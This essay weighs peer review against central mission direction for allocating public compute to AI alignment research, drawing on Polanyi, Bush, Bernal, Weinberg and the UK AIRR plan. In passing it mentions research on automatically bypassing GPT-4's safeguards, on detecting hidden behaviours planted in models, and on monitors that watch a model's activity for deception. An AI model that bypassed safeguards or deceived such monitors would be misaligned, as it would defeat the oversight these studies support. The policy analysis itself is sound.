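# Peer Review or Mission Direction: How to Allocate Compute for Alignment Research

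## Compute for alignment research and who decides its use

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, including as those systems become more capable. Researchers do it in universities, small non-profit groups and the companies that build the largest models. Much of it consists of experiments, which need compute, the processing power used to train, run and study AI models. This mostly means time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. The large AI companies have enormous numbers of GPUs. Most researchers elsewhere cannot buy enough compute for the bigger experiments, so governments and charities give some away, and someone has to decide who gets it.

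One view is that researchers should propose projects and other researchers should judge them, as in most academic science. Another is that a central body should set a strategy for alignment and give compute to the work that fits it. A third would divide the decision between government and experts. The question is somewhat urgent because AI is advancing quickly and alignment may fall behind. OpenAI acknowledged this risk in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of how it uses AI in its own research: "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

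How much compute a project needs depends heavily on the kind of work. Theory needs almost none. A theorist with paper and a laptop might use complexity theory, the mathematics of how hard problems are to compute, to study whether a weak overseer can check a stronger system's answers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, needs a moderate amount, because the researcher runs an open model (one whose learned numbers, or weights, anyone may copy) on many inputs and records its internal activity. Training experiments can need a great deal, because the researcher changes how a model learns and may have to train it many times to see whether the change worked.

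Nobody seems to have measured the compute needs of alignment research separately. The nearest evidence is from a study of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 6,000 papers from eight conferences. Studies of pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from general data, reported significantly more GPUs than studies of later fine-tuning or of finished models. The number of GPUs did not differ significantly by field or method. Many alignment experiments only fine-tune an existing model, so training experiments in alignment differ widely in how much compute they need.

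### What a GPU-hour buys

Public programmes usually award compute in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour, so dividing an award by the hours in its period gives the number of GPUs it could keep running continuously. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder of research, offers newcomers up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months through its Gateway route, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Three months contain about 2,190 hours, so the full award equals about 5 GPUs running continuously. An award of 1,000,000 GPU-hours over a year (8,760 hours) equals about 114 GPUs.

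Five GPUs is close to what an ordinary project uses. Hao and colleagues found a median of four GPUs per accepted paper, and the authors they surveyed reported a median project length of 123 days. Four GPUs running for that long would use just under 12,000 GPU-hours. The mean was 46 GPUs, more than ten times the median, because a few projects were very large. Papers also often understate GPU use. Among first authors for whom both a published and a self-reported count existed, 46% said they had used more GPUs than their paper indicated, possibly because some experiments were left out of the final text. A funder that sized its awards from published papers would probably make them too small.

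All of these amounts are tiny compared with what companies use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates company compute at the end of 2025 in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. OpenAI had about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million, with wide margins of error (for OpenAI, 1.25 to 2.19 million). If each GPU in a public award counts as one H100, OpenAI's chips would supply 1,000,000 GPU-hours in about 34 minutes and the Gateway award in 21 seconds.

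That comparison overstates the companies' research compute, since roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its users. The research half would use up the million hours in about 70 minutes. Epoch AI does not separate alignment from other research, so the most relevant figure, the companies' compute for alignment, is missing. The fleets have also grown since then. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and the infrastructure around it, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, it would take about eight hours to spend as much as the entire budget of The Alignment Project, an international grant fund of just over £27 million that OpenAI helps to finance.

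No public programme is going to close a gap of this size. Whoever allocates public compute is choosing which smaller questions deserve an answer.

### How compute differs from grant money

Much of the evidence in this debate concerns grants of money, and compute behaves differently in several ways.

Unused GPU time can't be saved for later, as unspent money can. An allocation, a grant of computing time to a project, therefore usually has an end date, and the operator of a public machine wants a queue of people who are ready to start. A company always has such a queue. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its new Astra model, and in the following week the GPUs allocated to one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. OpenAI reported that work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. Spare compute goes to whatever work is next in the queue,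 so alignment work will get it only if it is already waiting or if someone has reserved a share for it.

Hardware also dates quickly. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the machines in the United States' national AI research resource pilot were together equivalent to about 5,000 H100s when the pilot began in January 2024. About 87.5% of that capacity was in one supercomputer, Summit, which was due for retirement that October. Expectations also change. In the language-processing papers that *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers, median reported GPU capacity rose about fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025. If a strategy fixes an allocation in GPU-hours five years ahead, no one can know how much that allocation will be worth to researchers when they receive it.

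Some projects also need many GPUs at the same time. A million GPU-hours can mean 114 GPUs for a year or 1,000 GPUs for six weeks, and a team that wants to train a sizeable model may be able to use only the second arrangement. Splitting a computer among fifty small projects can leave nobody able to do a large run. The American pilot spread its capacity over six centres and, as CSET pointed out, no single project could have all of it.

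Finally, compute is useless without people to use it. The Gateway award comes with the statement "No funding is provided", so the salaries of the researcher and any engineer who keeps the jobs running must come from somewhere else. On a larger British route, according to Startup Mag, newcomers start with a trial month and receive their full block of hours only after showing that they can use it, for example by consuming 10,000 GPU-hours.

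In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten schemes that give academics access to advanced AI models or compute, and seven reported no measure of use or results. Lavinda had also won 25 seats on an AI company's service for a research team at an American university. Eighteen days after being asked for permission to use them, the university had given no substantive answer. One case cannot show how often this happens, and it concerned software accounts rather than GPUs. But it does show that access can be awarded without being used, so a funder comparing two methods of allocation would need to know how many of the awarded hours were used.

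### How scarce compute is outside companies

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey which found that a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and that 85% had no budget for renting cloud compute. Four is also the median number of GPUs used in published papers. Academics may have the compute they need, or they may be choosing projects that fit on four GPUs. Counting papers cannot settle which is true, because the count omits projects that researchers lacked the compute to try.

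Compute and influence are only loosely linked. Hao and colleagues found a modest correlation between the number of GPUs and citations. The correlation with total processing power was stronger, though rich institutions have other advantages that attract citations. Among language-processing papers that gave a GPU count in 2025, just 11.7% used nine or more. People can evidently publish with little compute. A shortage is more likely to keep them from studying particular questions, especially those that involve training large models.

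There is less evidence from safety research itself, but it supports the same conclusion. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, runs a free cluster of 80 A100s (the Nvidia generation before the H100) for safety researchers. The *CAIS Compute Cluster* page lists more than 150 active users, about two per GPU, and around 100 papers. Some of these became well known, including one on a method for automatically bypassing GPT-4's safeguards. So a cluster that is tiny by OpenAI's standards has supported a good deal of research. It no longer takes new applications from outside. The Center gives no reason, and excess demand is the obvious explanation but only a guess.

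Those who rent compute are less secure. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, a call for proposals from a non-profit funder, says that most independent science and safety projects rent, and warns of rising prices and unreliable access. Foresight is making the case for its own grants, but the complaint is common. Outside evaluators, who test new models for dangerous abilities, told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that larger tests use ever more compute, and that companies often give them a single shared connection to a model, with capped use. More GPU-hours on a public machine would not raise the cap, because the company keeps the model on its own computers.

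Company researchers are short of compute too, though on a different scale. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research group at the chipmaker Nvidia, told Fortune (2026), "We're all supply constrained."

Lack of compute probably limits training experiments and large-scale testing a lot, interpretability work on large models somewhat, and theory hardly at all. A programme that provides only GPU-hours therefore favours some areas of alignment research before anyone has judged a proposal.

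### AI agents as research labour

Until recently, compute was only research equipment, but AI agents are now making it a source of labour as well. Agents are models that carry out a task over many steps, writing and running code as they go. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

In November the company published further measurements in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the period.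 In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would, in theory, give up 40% of their team to have the most advanced agents for three months.

The median researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. This rise fits the monthly doubling Emberson describes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The smallest typical grant from The Alignment Project, £50,000, would cover one researcher's use at the October rate for five or six weeks. OpenAI's own costs are presumably below list price, but an outside researcher must either pay list price for the same agents or run an open model as an agent on awarded GPU-hours.

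If agents can write the code and watch the runs, a compute award without staff is less likely to go to waste. But demand for compute also loses its natural limit, because a project can now use compute both for its experiments and for the agents that carry them out. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, and it hopes to build an automated alignment researcher.

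Agents remain weak at deciding what is worth doing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found that open-ended projects were still hard for them, but called the result tentative. OpenAI's own staff criticised the agents' research judgement, and people there still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. Review panels and research directors also choose questions and judge results. If agents make the rest of the work easier, more will depend on how well people make those choices.

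### Five decisions

The question "who should allocate compute?" combines five decisions that different people can make: how much compute alignment gets, which research agendas receive it, which projects do, how much each project gets, and when to stop. A research agenda, such as interpretability, is a line of work built on one view of the problem and how to solve it.

In peer review, other researchers with relevant expertise judge a proposal. In mission direction, a central body allocates resources according to how well work serves a goal it has set. This body often acts through a programme manager, who has authority to design a research programme, choose its projects and stop them. In their pure forms, the two methods assign decisions as follows.

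| Decision | Peer review | Mission direction |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute alignment gets | The government, donor or company that pays | The same, sometimes on the central body's advice |
| Which agendas | Nobody directly; the mix follows from what researchers propose and reviewers favour | The central body, in its strategy |
| Which projects | Reviewers, by scoring or ranking proposals | The programme manager, often with outside advice |
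| How much each project gets | The applicant asks; reviewers and technical staff check the request | The programme manager, according to the plan |
| When to stop | Usually nobody; the award runs to its end date | The programme manager, at any point |

Real programmes combine features from different columns. A funder can invite proposals on safety as a theme and leave the choice of projects to reviewers. The funder then decides only part of the agenda. Even the British trial month gives only a limited power to stop projects. It catches projects that fail to use their hours, but a project that uses them all on a failed idea would pass.

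Arguments go wrong when they use evidence about one decision to settle another. If reviewers turn out to be poor at ranking proposals, that is a reason against having them choose projects, but it doesn't show that a central body can pick the right research agendas. Peer review and mission direction are both ways to divide the total compute, so neither would address the complaint that alignment gets too little of it.

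Defining safety research can also be a way of choosing agendas, though this is easy to miss. The papers supported by the Center for AI Safety's cluster include work on the inner mechanisms of language models and on detecting hidden behaviours planted in them, as well as a study of malware on Android phones. Someone decided that all of this was safety research, and because the cluster had 80 GPUs to share, that decision affected how much compute was left for other work.

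## The case for letting researchers propose and peers choose

The classic argument for leaving research to researchers is that the facts a planner would need are scattered among thousands of specialists and change with every result they publish. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, made this argument against a movement of British scientists, some of them encouraged by reports of Soviet planning, who wanted research to serve declared social goals. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) called that aim "impossible and indeed nonsensical".

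### Polanyi's argument

Polanyi asks the reader to imagine a huge jigsaw puzzle that many helpers must finish as fast as possible. If the organiser divides the pieces among the helpers and each works alone, hardly any of each helper's pieces fit together. Giving every helper a duplicate set is only a little better. The helpers do well when they all work on one puzzle in sight of each other, because each piece placed creates an opening that someone else may be the first to notice. If the organiser decides every move, the group can do no better than the organiser alone.

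Scientists read each other's published results, notice problems that have become solvable, and take on those that suit their skills and equipment. Polanyi called this "coordination by mutual adjustment of independent initiatives" and compared it to a market, in which producers respond to prices without a central plan. Nobody has to understand the whole field, as long as the person best placed to take each step takes it.

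Someone still has to judge quality, and no scientist understands more than a tiny part of science. Polanyi argues that specialists can usually judge work in the areas next to their own. These areas overlap, forming chains that run from astronomy to medicine, and agreement between neighbouring specialists keeps standards roughly equal along each chain. The standards themselves conflict, because work that fits accepted views rates higher on plausibility and scientific value, while work that upsets those views rates higher on originality.

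If standards are comparable across fields, a funder can award grants simply by following scientific opinion, moving resources out of areas that have stagnated and into areas where good researchers are doing good work. Polanyi didn't mind whether the money came from one public source or many private ones, so a single national supercomputer is compatible with his view as long as researchers decide who uses it.

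Polanyi thought no planner could improve on this because the uses of research are so hard to foresee. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were on a BBC discussion programme, and neither could think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. Nobody could have planned relativity with the bomb in mind. But the example supports central direction more than Polanyi suggests, because a centrally directed wartime programme built the bomb quickly once physicists had made the discoveries.

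His other evidence comes from British universities. In 1945 the University Grants Committee worried that universities were filling posts according to fashion, and it asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi reluctantly helped with the list for chemistry. His committee recommended a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody at Manchester, where he was a professor of chemistry, ever mentioned the recommendation to him. He concluded that the Royal Society had shown that effective central coordination was impossible. That conclusion is much too strong. The universities were free to ignore the Society's advice, and a body that controls a supercomputer has more power than an adviser.

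Polanyi preferred Manchester's approach to its chair of physics, which was to appoint the most eminent physicist it could get. In about thirty years, without any plan, the chair passed from a specialist in spectroscopy to specialists in radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays. Manchester was choosing people, and Polanyi said nothing about panels that score project proposals. A compute programme in his spirit might give strong researchers a standing block of GPU-hours, with little scrutiny of how they planned to use it. Peer review of projects is one way to follow scientific opinion, but perhaps not the one he would have picked.

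### Bush's case for free inquiry

Vannevar Bush reached a similar view after several years running the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which organised American research during the Second World War. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, a report to the president, Bush (1945) attributed broad scientific progress to "the free play of free intellects, working on subjects of their own choice". He wanted the government to fund basic research through a new agency run by people who understood research, and to leave the method and scope of the work to universities and institutes. Congress created the National Science Foundation five years later.

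Bush argued that some basic research is certain to prove useful, but nobody can say in advance which projects will. Many of the scientists who led the development of radar had spent the years before the war studying the atomic nucleus. A funder who backed only work with a visible military use would probably not have funded that research.

Bush was less absolute than Polanyi. He credited government coordination with getting penicillin from the laboratory to the troops in a fraction of the usual time, though he added that the government had not dictated how any institution did its share. He also noted that most war research applied existing knowledge. He thought, roughly, that direction suits development but that researchers should be left free when the aim is discovery.

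He also said the government should support research that needs "expensive capital facilities beyond the capacity of private institutions." Compute for alignment fits that description well. But this is an argument about how much the public should pay, not about who should choose the projects.

### Disagreement about alignment

Alignment researchers disagree about which projects to fund and about what would count as progress. One of the first papers under review at Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal for the field, discusses 23 approaches to keeping control of superintelligent AI, including shutdown buttons, debates between AI systems, interpretability and AI with mathematical proofs of safety. Developers could combine many of these methods, so the deeper disagreement is about progress. Some researchers test and repair the models that companies sell today. Others doubt that such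 findings will hold for much more capable systems and want theory that does not depend on any particular model.

A central body that picks an agenda under these conditions may pick the wrong one, and everyone who relies on its compute then shares the mistake. Several independent choosers are less likely to all make the same mistake.

Suppose, for illustration, that any chooser has a 30% chance of backing an agenda that turns out to help. A single body that puts all its compute on one agenda has a 70% chance of missing. If five choosers each control a fifth of the compute and their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. On average, 30% of the compute reaches useful work in both cases, so splitting it reduces the risk of total failure without increasing the average. This reduction is valuable if a fifth of the compute is enough to make an agenda productive,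 but much less valuable if the decisive experiment needs all the compute.

The result also depends heavily on the choosers being independent. If all five follow the same fashion half the time, the chance that they all miss rises to about 43%. Reviewers who trained in the same few groups and read the same papers could easily be this similar. A panel that puts every proposal into one ranking is closer to one chooser than to five. The argument therefore supports having several panels or funders with separate shares of compute more than it supports peer review itself.

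Defenders of peer choice can argue that a central body, even one that deliberately spreads its compute over many agendas, will support only agendas it has heard of and takes seriously. An open call can bring in people whom a strategist would not have thought to ask. The Alignment Project, for example, offers researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science grants of up to £1 million and access to compute, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). A cognitive scientist can apply without knowing anyone at an AI company. A board of outside experts guides the project.

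### What review is for

The founders of Alignment Journal have given the most detailed recent defence of peer judgement from inside the field. Their case is about finished papers, so it applies only partly to compute. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* in October that the journal was open for submissions.

In their April plan, *An Alignment Journal*, the founders argue that expert attention is scarce and that the field uses it poorly. Traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with alignment. Machine learning conferences are faster, but their reviewers are rushed and reward short-term capability gains. Online forums are faster still, but only the most popular posts get close expert scrutiny. In the founders' view, good review improves the work and shows outsiders, including funders, which results to trust.

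That last purpose matters for compute because an official awarding GPU-hours may not be able to tell a strong alignment result from a weak one, and a public record of expert opinion would help. Most peer review adds very little to that record, because readers learn only that a journal accepted the paper. The founders therefore want a reviewer to write a "reviewer abstract" for every accepted paper, with one to three paragraphs on its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. They tried this at a 2025 conference and found little conflict between reviewers and authors.

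A compute programme could do something similar by publishing reviewers' reasons with each award, so that outsiders could later check whether the reasons held up. A strategic body could publish its reasons too, so peer review has an advantage here only if reviewers record their judgements separately, including dissents, and the programme doesn't merge them into one score.

Careful review is expensive. Alignment Journal's founders expect to pay $500 to $2,000 for each review and think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so review would add 1.5% to 6% to that cost. Finding reviewers may be harder than finding the money. Soon after its launch, the journal listed four papers that needed nine reviewers in total and had three. The journal was new, so this may improve, but a compute programme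 would draw on the same small group of experts.

The founders let researchers nominate themselves to review a particular paper, which should bring in people from outside the usual circles. They concede that an anonymous reviewer could still unfairly block a good paper. A rejected paper can go to another journal, but a researcher who loses a bid for time on the only large public machine may have nowhere else to go.

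### Whether alignment has shared standards

Polanyi's chain of overlapping expertise works only if researchers in neighbouring areas agree on what good work looks like, and in alignment they may not. A theorist may think tests of current models are irrelevant, while someone who runs those tests may think the theory is unfalsifiable. If the two camps review each other's proposals, the scores may mostly reflect which one supplied more reviewers.

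Growth could make this worse. New money attracts people, including some whose projects have little to do with the hard parts of alignment, and they soon review proposals too. Alignment has no test as good as the clinical trials that eventually expose ineffective treatments in medicine, least of all for systems that don't exist yet, so poor standards could last a long time.

One reply is that the overlap is larger than it looks. *The Alignment Journal*, a September 2026 statement of the journal's scope and staff, lists senior editors who include a mathematician, a theoretical neuroscientist and specialists in reinforcement learning. They make editorial policy by consensus, which is some evidence of common ground, though mostly among people who value theory. Reviewers who disagree about agendas can also agree on narrower matters, such as whether an experiment could answer its question or whether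 it needs 100,000 GPU-hours.

Defenders can also point out that if the field can't tell which agenda is working, a central strategist can't tell any better than reviewers can. This seems right to me, but it is a reason to be less confident in either method and does little to show that reviewers choose well.

Polanyi's helpers also need to see the whole puzzle, but alignment researchers can't, because AI companies do much of the work and do not publish all of it. Outside researchers may therefore repeat experiments or miss openings. The companies also have influence over peer review, because they employ many of the people best qualified to do it. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but argues for a more moderate version of his conclusions. For alignment, a moderate version would at least need firm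 rules on conflicts of interest.

### What peers reward

Even a community with excellent shared standards may aim at something other than safety. Researchers build careers on work their peers admire, and a dull project that lowers a real risk may earn little admiration. *How Academic Science Gave Its Soul to the Publishing Industry* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2020) argues more broadly that the self-government of science ended up serving publishers' business model and undermining the goals of science policy.

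The new journal's rules show how this gap can arise. Its editors ask for claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. According to *The Alignment Journal*, they will usually decline, without review, tests of a model's dangerous abilities or tendencies that bring no theoretical or conceptual advance. The same goes for new benchmarks and for attacks on safeguards that do not engage with theory. Yet a developer deciding whether to release a model might need those tests. A funder that awarded GPU-hours by these criteria would probably reject some of the work that made the Center for AI Safety's cluster well known.

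The editors are filling a gap that other venues leave, and they do welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced models. They have not proposed their criteria as a way to allocate compute. A funder could write different criteria and ask reviewers to score each proposal by how much it would reduce risk. Reviewers would still choose the projects, but whoever defined the risk would already have made part of the strategic choice.

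Urgency is a harder problem for Polanyi's followers, because he allowed that scientists willingly turn to tasks of public interest in an emergency. Anyone who expects AI to escape human control within a few years can argue that this is one. Defenders of peer choice can reply with Bush's account of the war, in which coordination sped up penicillin after scientists had discovered it, when the remaining task was to produce it in quantity. Some alignment work is at that stage, such as running known tests on each new model, and defenders can let a central body direct it. On other questions, researchers still disagree about what a solution would look like, so there is nothing yet to scale up.

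## The case for directing compute from a central strategy

The British scientists whom Polanyi was answering saw mostly waste in the free initiative he admired. Their fullest statement was J. D. Bernal's *The Social Function of Science* (1939). Bernal, a crystallographer and communist, thought science would do far more good if it were planned.

### Bernal's planned science

Much of *The Social Function of Science* is a list of complaints, and Kerr (1939), in a review, picked out several that still sound familiar. Universities did not coordinate their research, and the grant system made long-term work impossible. The sciences had so little contact with each other that subjects between them went undeveloped. Industry paid for much of the research, so money went to the physical sciences, where a return was likely, while biology and social research lacked funding.

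Bernal also denied that a system without a plan awards funding on merit. In *How Much Does the Scientific Ecosystem Change over Time?* (Occam's Typewriter, 2025), the physicist Athene Donald quotes his account of how English research got its money: "Somebody who knows the Prime Minister suggests that something might be done". On this view, every funding system has priorities, and a published plan at least lets people argue about them.

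According to Times Higher Education's *Selling science short*, the scientists in Bernal's movement accepted that the civil service could never run science. They wanted people with a wide knowledge of both science and social needs to name the priority areas and keep a balance between basic and applied work. In *The Social Function of Science*, an essay that preceded the book, Bernal (1938) wrote of collaboration among scientists that "Not orders, but advice, determine action". That is much gentler than the planning Polanyi attacked. Bernal doesn't explain in the essay what happens when a researcher ignores the advice, but on a public supercomputer that researcher gets no GPU-hours.

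Bernal's model was the Soviet Union, where the state backed the false biology of Trofim Lysenko. Polanyi used the affair to show how far state direction could corrupt a science. Sheehan, in *J D Bernal*, defends Bernal's politics but concedes that Bernal did not seem to realise how grave the dispute over genetics had become. A body that hands out GPU-hours has nothing like the Soviet state's power, and researchers it turns down can still publish and look for compute elsewhere. But as in the Soviet system, people who depend on a director could have good reason not to say that the director is wrong.

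### Weinberg's criteria

A planner needs some way to compare fields that have little in common. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed one in a 1963 paper. In the version for physicists, *Criteria for scientific choice*, Weinberg (1964) expected science to demand more than society could give it. Governments would then have to choose between fields such as high-energy physics and oceanography.

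Bromley (2003), in *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?*, summarises Weinberg's scheme. The two internal criteria are whether a field is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent. The external criteria are technological merit, social merit and scientific merit, by which Weinberg meant how much the field helps neighbouring fields. Researchers in a field are well placed to judge the internal criteria but have no special authority on the external ones. For example, an excellent particle physicist may be a poor judge of how much particle physics society needs.

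Weinberg thought the external criteria mattered more, and he graded five fields to show how they worked. *Criteria for scientific choice I II*, a set of notes on his papers, reproduces the grades. Molecular biology ranked highest. High-energy physics had superb people and endless interesting problems, but Weinberg marked it down for being remote from other sciences and from human needs, and complained that it took talent that other fields could use better. He thought nuclear energy deserved strong support even if it got very low marks for its people and its links to other sciences.

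This is a serious criticism of using ordinary peer review to allocate compute. Reviewers can tell whether an experiment is sound and the team is able, but a proposal can pass both tests and still make no difference to whether AI systems stay under control. Someone also has to ask the external question of whether the work would make that difference. If advanced AI is as dangerous as many alignment researchers fear, solving alignment has enormous social merit, and Weinberg's treatment of nuclear energy suggests that the field should get a great deal of compute even while it is immature.

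His treatment of the behavioural sciences suggests the opposite. He thought them important and their researchers able, but the fields lacked generally accepted starting points, so he considered it fortunate that they cost little. Alignment researchers disagree about what would count as progress, so their field seems much more like psychology in 1963 than like reactor engineering.

*Two Open Letters*, an exchange between Victor Weisskopf and Weinberg over the low grade for high-energy physics, offers a partial way out. Weisskopf, who ran the European laboratory CERN, pointed out that relativity also has little bearing on most other research, yet its insight into space and time would have justified a huge effort. Weinberg answered that relativity had been cheap, and that he had "no argument at all about cheap discoveries". Alignment theory similarly needs little compute, so a compute strategy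 can leave theorists alone and apply external criteria to large training experiments, where projects compete for the same hours.

### A British proposal for compute directors

The UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), an independent report by Matt Clifford, explicitly proposes allocating public compute this way. Its third recommendation concerns the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the country's public AI supercomputers, and calls for appointing "mission-focused 'AIRR programme directors' with significant autonomy". The role is modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency, and ARIA, a newer British agency for ambitious research. Directors would provide large amounts of compute "quickly and independently" to promising projects of national importance.

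The plan's stated reason is that "spreading large amounts of compute thinly will have little impact". This is nearly self-evident for work that needs many GPUs at once, because a team that needs 1,000 gets nothing useful from 20. The plan also called for AIRR to be able to train several AI models a year, which is work of this kind. The claim is doubtful as a general rule, because the plan offers no evidence for it and a lot of research came out of the Center for AI Safety's small shared cluster.

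The neighbouring recommendation would expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030 and turn it into clusters that combine compute with data and talent. The UK government agreed to the third recommendation, but its *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) promised mission-focused allocation plans without mentioning directors.

Clifford was writing about AI research in general, and the recommendation does not mention alignment. Few alignment researchers seem to have explicitly called for a central plan. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (2023), by Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues from three British institutes and OpenAI, proposed a limited form of central control. Anyone who received a larger amount of public compute would have to meet extra requirements, such as showing responsible use or accepting outside review. That would let the state restrain risky projects,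 but it would not direct researchers toward any particular alignment agenda. The case for going further has to rest on the nature of the alignment problem.

### Working to a deadline

A method for keeping an AI system under control is worth much less if researchers find it after developers have built and released the system, whereas relativity would have been just as valuable if Einstein had found it ten years later. AI companies largely set the deadline for alignment research, and alignment researchers have to work to it.

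A central body can decide which questions need answers before models reach a certain level of ability, and start the slowest experiments first. Under pure peer review, nobody is responsible for this planning, because each panel judges only the proposals it receives and no proposal covers the whole timetable.

Calls for proposals also delay research. Suppose a call takes six months from opening to award, and an agenda needs three experiments, each of which depends on the one before. A team that applies separately for each will spend 18 months waiting, which is half the time available if the deadline is three years away. A director who can release the next block of compute hours within a week avoids almost all of that delay. Delay also matters because companies keep releasing new models, so the systems a team proposed to study may be out of date by the time it gets its hours.

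Bernal drew a similar lesson from the Second World War. In 1943 he told a conference in London that scientists had learned from wartime organisation, for the first time, how to work quickly and effectively.

A peer panel could achieve some of this speed without a director by approving all three experiments at once and releasing the hours in stages. A harder problem is that nobody knows the deadline. A director who is certain that two years remain will drop any project that takes longer, and if ten years remain, the field will have lost eight years of groundwork. Researchers who choose their own projects will disagree about the deadline, so their work will cover a range of dates without central planning.

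### Work that brings no credit

Alignment resembles the border subjects that Bernal described as neglected, because it draws on machine learning, mathematics, computer security and cognitive science and belongs fully to none of them. It needs people to repeat another team's experiment on a larger model, keep old tests working, and check that a safeguard survives further training, but such work earns little credit in any of these disciplines. Even Alignment Journal will usually reject routine tests of dangerous abilities.

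Reviewers can only choose among the proposals they receive, so even better reviewers could not select work that nobody has proposed. A director can notice that the work is missing and commission it.

Bernal's point about industrial money may also apply to alignment research. A company has a commercial reason to pay for safety work that makes this year's product more reliable, but less reason to pay for work on systems that no one has built or for tests that might delay a launch. If so, public compute does the most good where companies leave gaps, and finding those gaps requires someone to look at the whole field.

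Peer review can partly fill these gaps if the funder announces a neglected subject as a theme and asks for proposals. A theme will attract researchers who want GPU-hours, but they still have to build careers afterwards, and their universities may not reward replications any more than before. A compute director faces the same obstacle. The director cannot pay an engineer in GPU-hours to maintain a set of tests for three years, so filling these gaps probably requires a budget for salaries as well as compute.

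### Experiments that need a minimum scale

An example with invented numbers can make Clifford's warning about thin spreading more precise. Suppose there are ten agendas with independent chances of success, and one success is enough. An agenda that gets all the compute has a 30% chance of success, while splitting the compute equally gives each agenda a 10% chance. The probability that all ten fail is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so spreading the compute gives about a 65% chance of at least one success, compared with 30% for concentrating it.

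Now suppose that a tenth of the compute is too little for a proper experiment, and each agenda's chance of success falls to 2%. The probability that all ten fail is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so spreading the compute gives about an 18% chance that at least one succeeds. Concentrating it is better, with a 30% chance of success.

The two strategies break even when a tenth of the compute gives each agenda about a 3.5% chance of success. If chances rose in proportion to compute, each agenda would have a 3% chance and the ten together about 26%, slightly worse than concentration, because more than one agenda sometimes succeeds when one would be enough. Spreading compute is therefore better only when the first tenth raises an agenda's chance noticeably more than later tenths do. This is plausible for interpretability work on a small open model, where a few GPUs allow many experiments. It is much less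 plausible for research on how a model's aims form during training, if the behaviour being studied appears only in large models.

The benefit of spreading compute also depends on how independent the agendas are. Suppose all ten assume that future AI systems will resemble today's, and that this assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each agenda has a 20% chance of success, and if it is false, none can succeed. Each agenda's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance of at least one success falls from 65% to about 45%. Spreading compute still beats concentrating it, but by much less.

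A real funder would also consider funding more than one agenda but fewer than ten. If a tenth of the compute gives an agenda only a 2% chance of success, as before, but a fifth is enough for a proper experiment and gives 15%, then five agendas have a 56% chance of at least one success, far better than either ten or one. I think a funder of large experiments should therefore make a few big awards, but it doesn't need a director to choose them, because it could tell a peer panel to pick five.

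Panels may find that difficult. Bromley, science adviser to the first President Bush, found most surveys that scientists wrote about their own fields less helpful for budgeting than he had hoped, because they made everything sound worthy of more money. He had earlier chaired a committee that did rank 69 branches of physics, with 200 physicists taking part. The committee never claimed a consensus, and Bromley said that ranking priorities was an effective way to make enemies. A director can refuse people more easily because doing so is part of the job.

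### Results that must fit together

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs evidence about that model. One team may have found a way to train models to be honest, and another may have built a monitor that reads a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Each method may work well alone, but the honesty training might change the activity that the monitor reads. If the teams worked on different models, no one will know whether it does. A central body could give both teams compute on the condition that they use the same model and test the two methods together.

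Fehér points out in *Science and Liberalism* that Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle analogy shows at most that outside direction is unnecessary, not that it is harmful. Even the first conclusion is shaky in alignment, because companies hide some of their work from other researchers, who would need to see it to coordinate without direction.

Fehér also reads Polanyi as accepting direction in applied science. Polanyi's example was lighting: the candle, the gas burner and the electric lamp serve one purpose but share hardly any principles, so an outsider can set the goal without disturbing the growth of a theory. Making a given AI system safe enough to release looks a lot like lighting, while working out why trained models acquire aims at all looks more like mechanics, where each advance deepens the last. Someone who agreed with Polanyi that the more theoretical work should not be directed could still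 let a director run the work on making systems safe to release.

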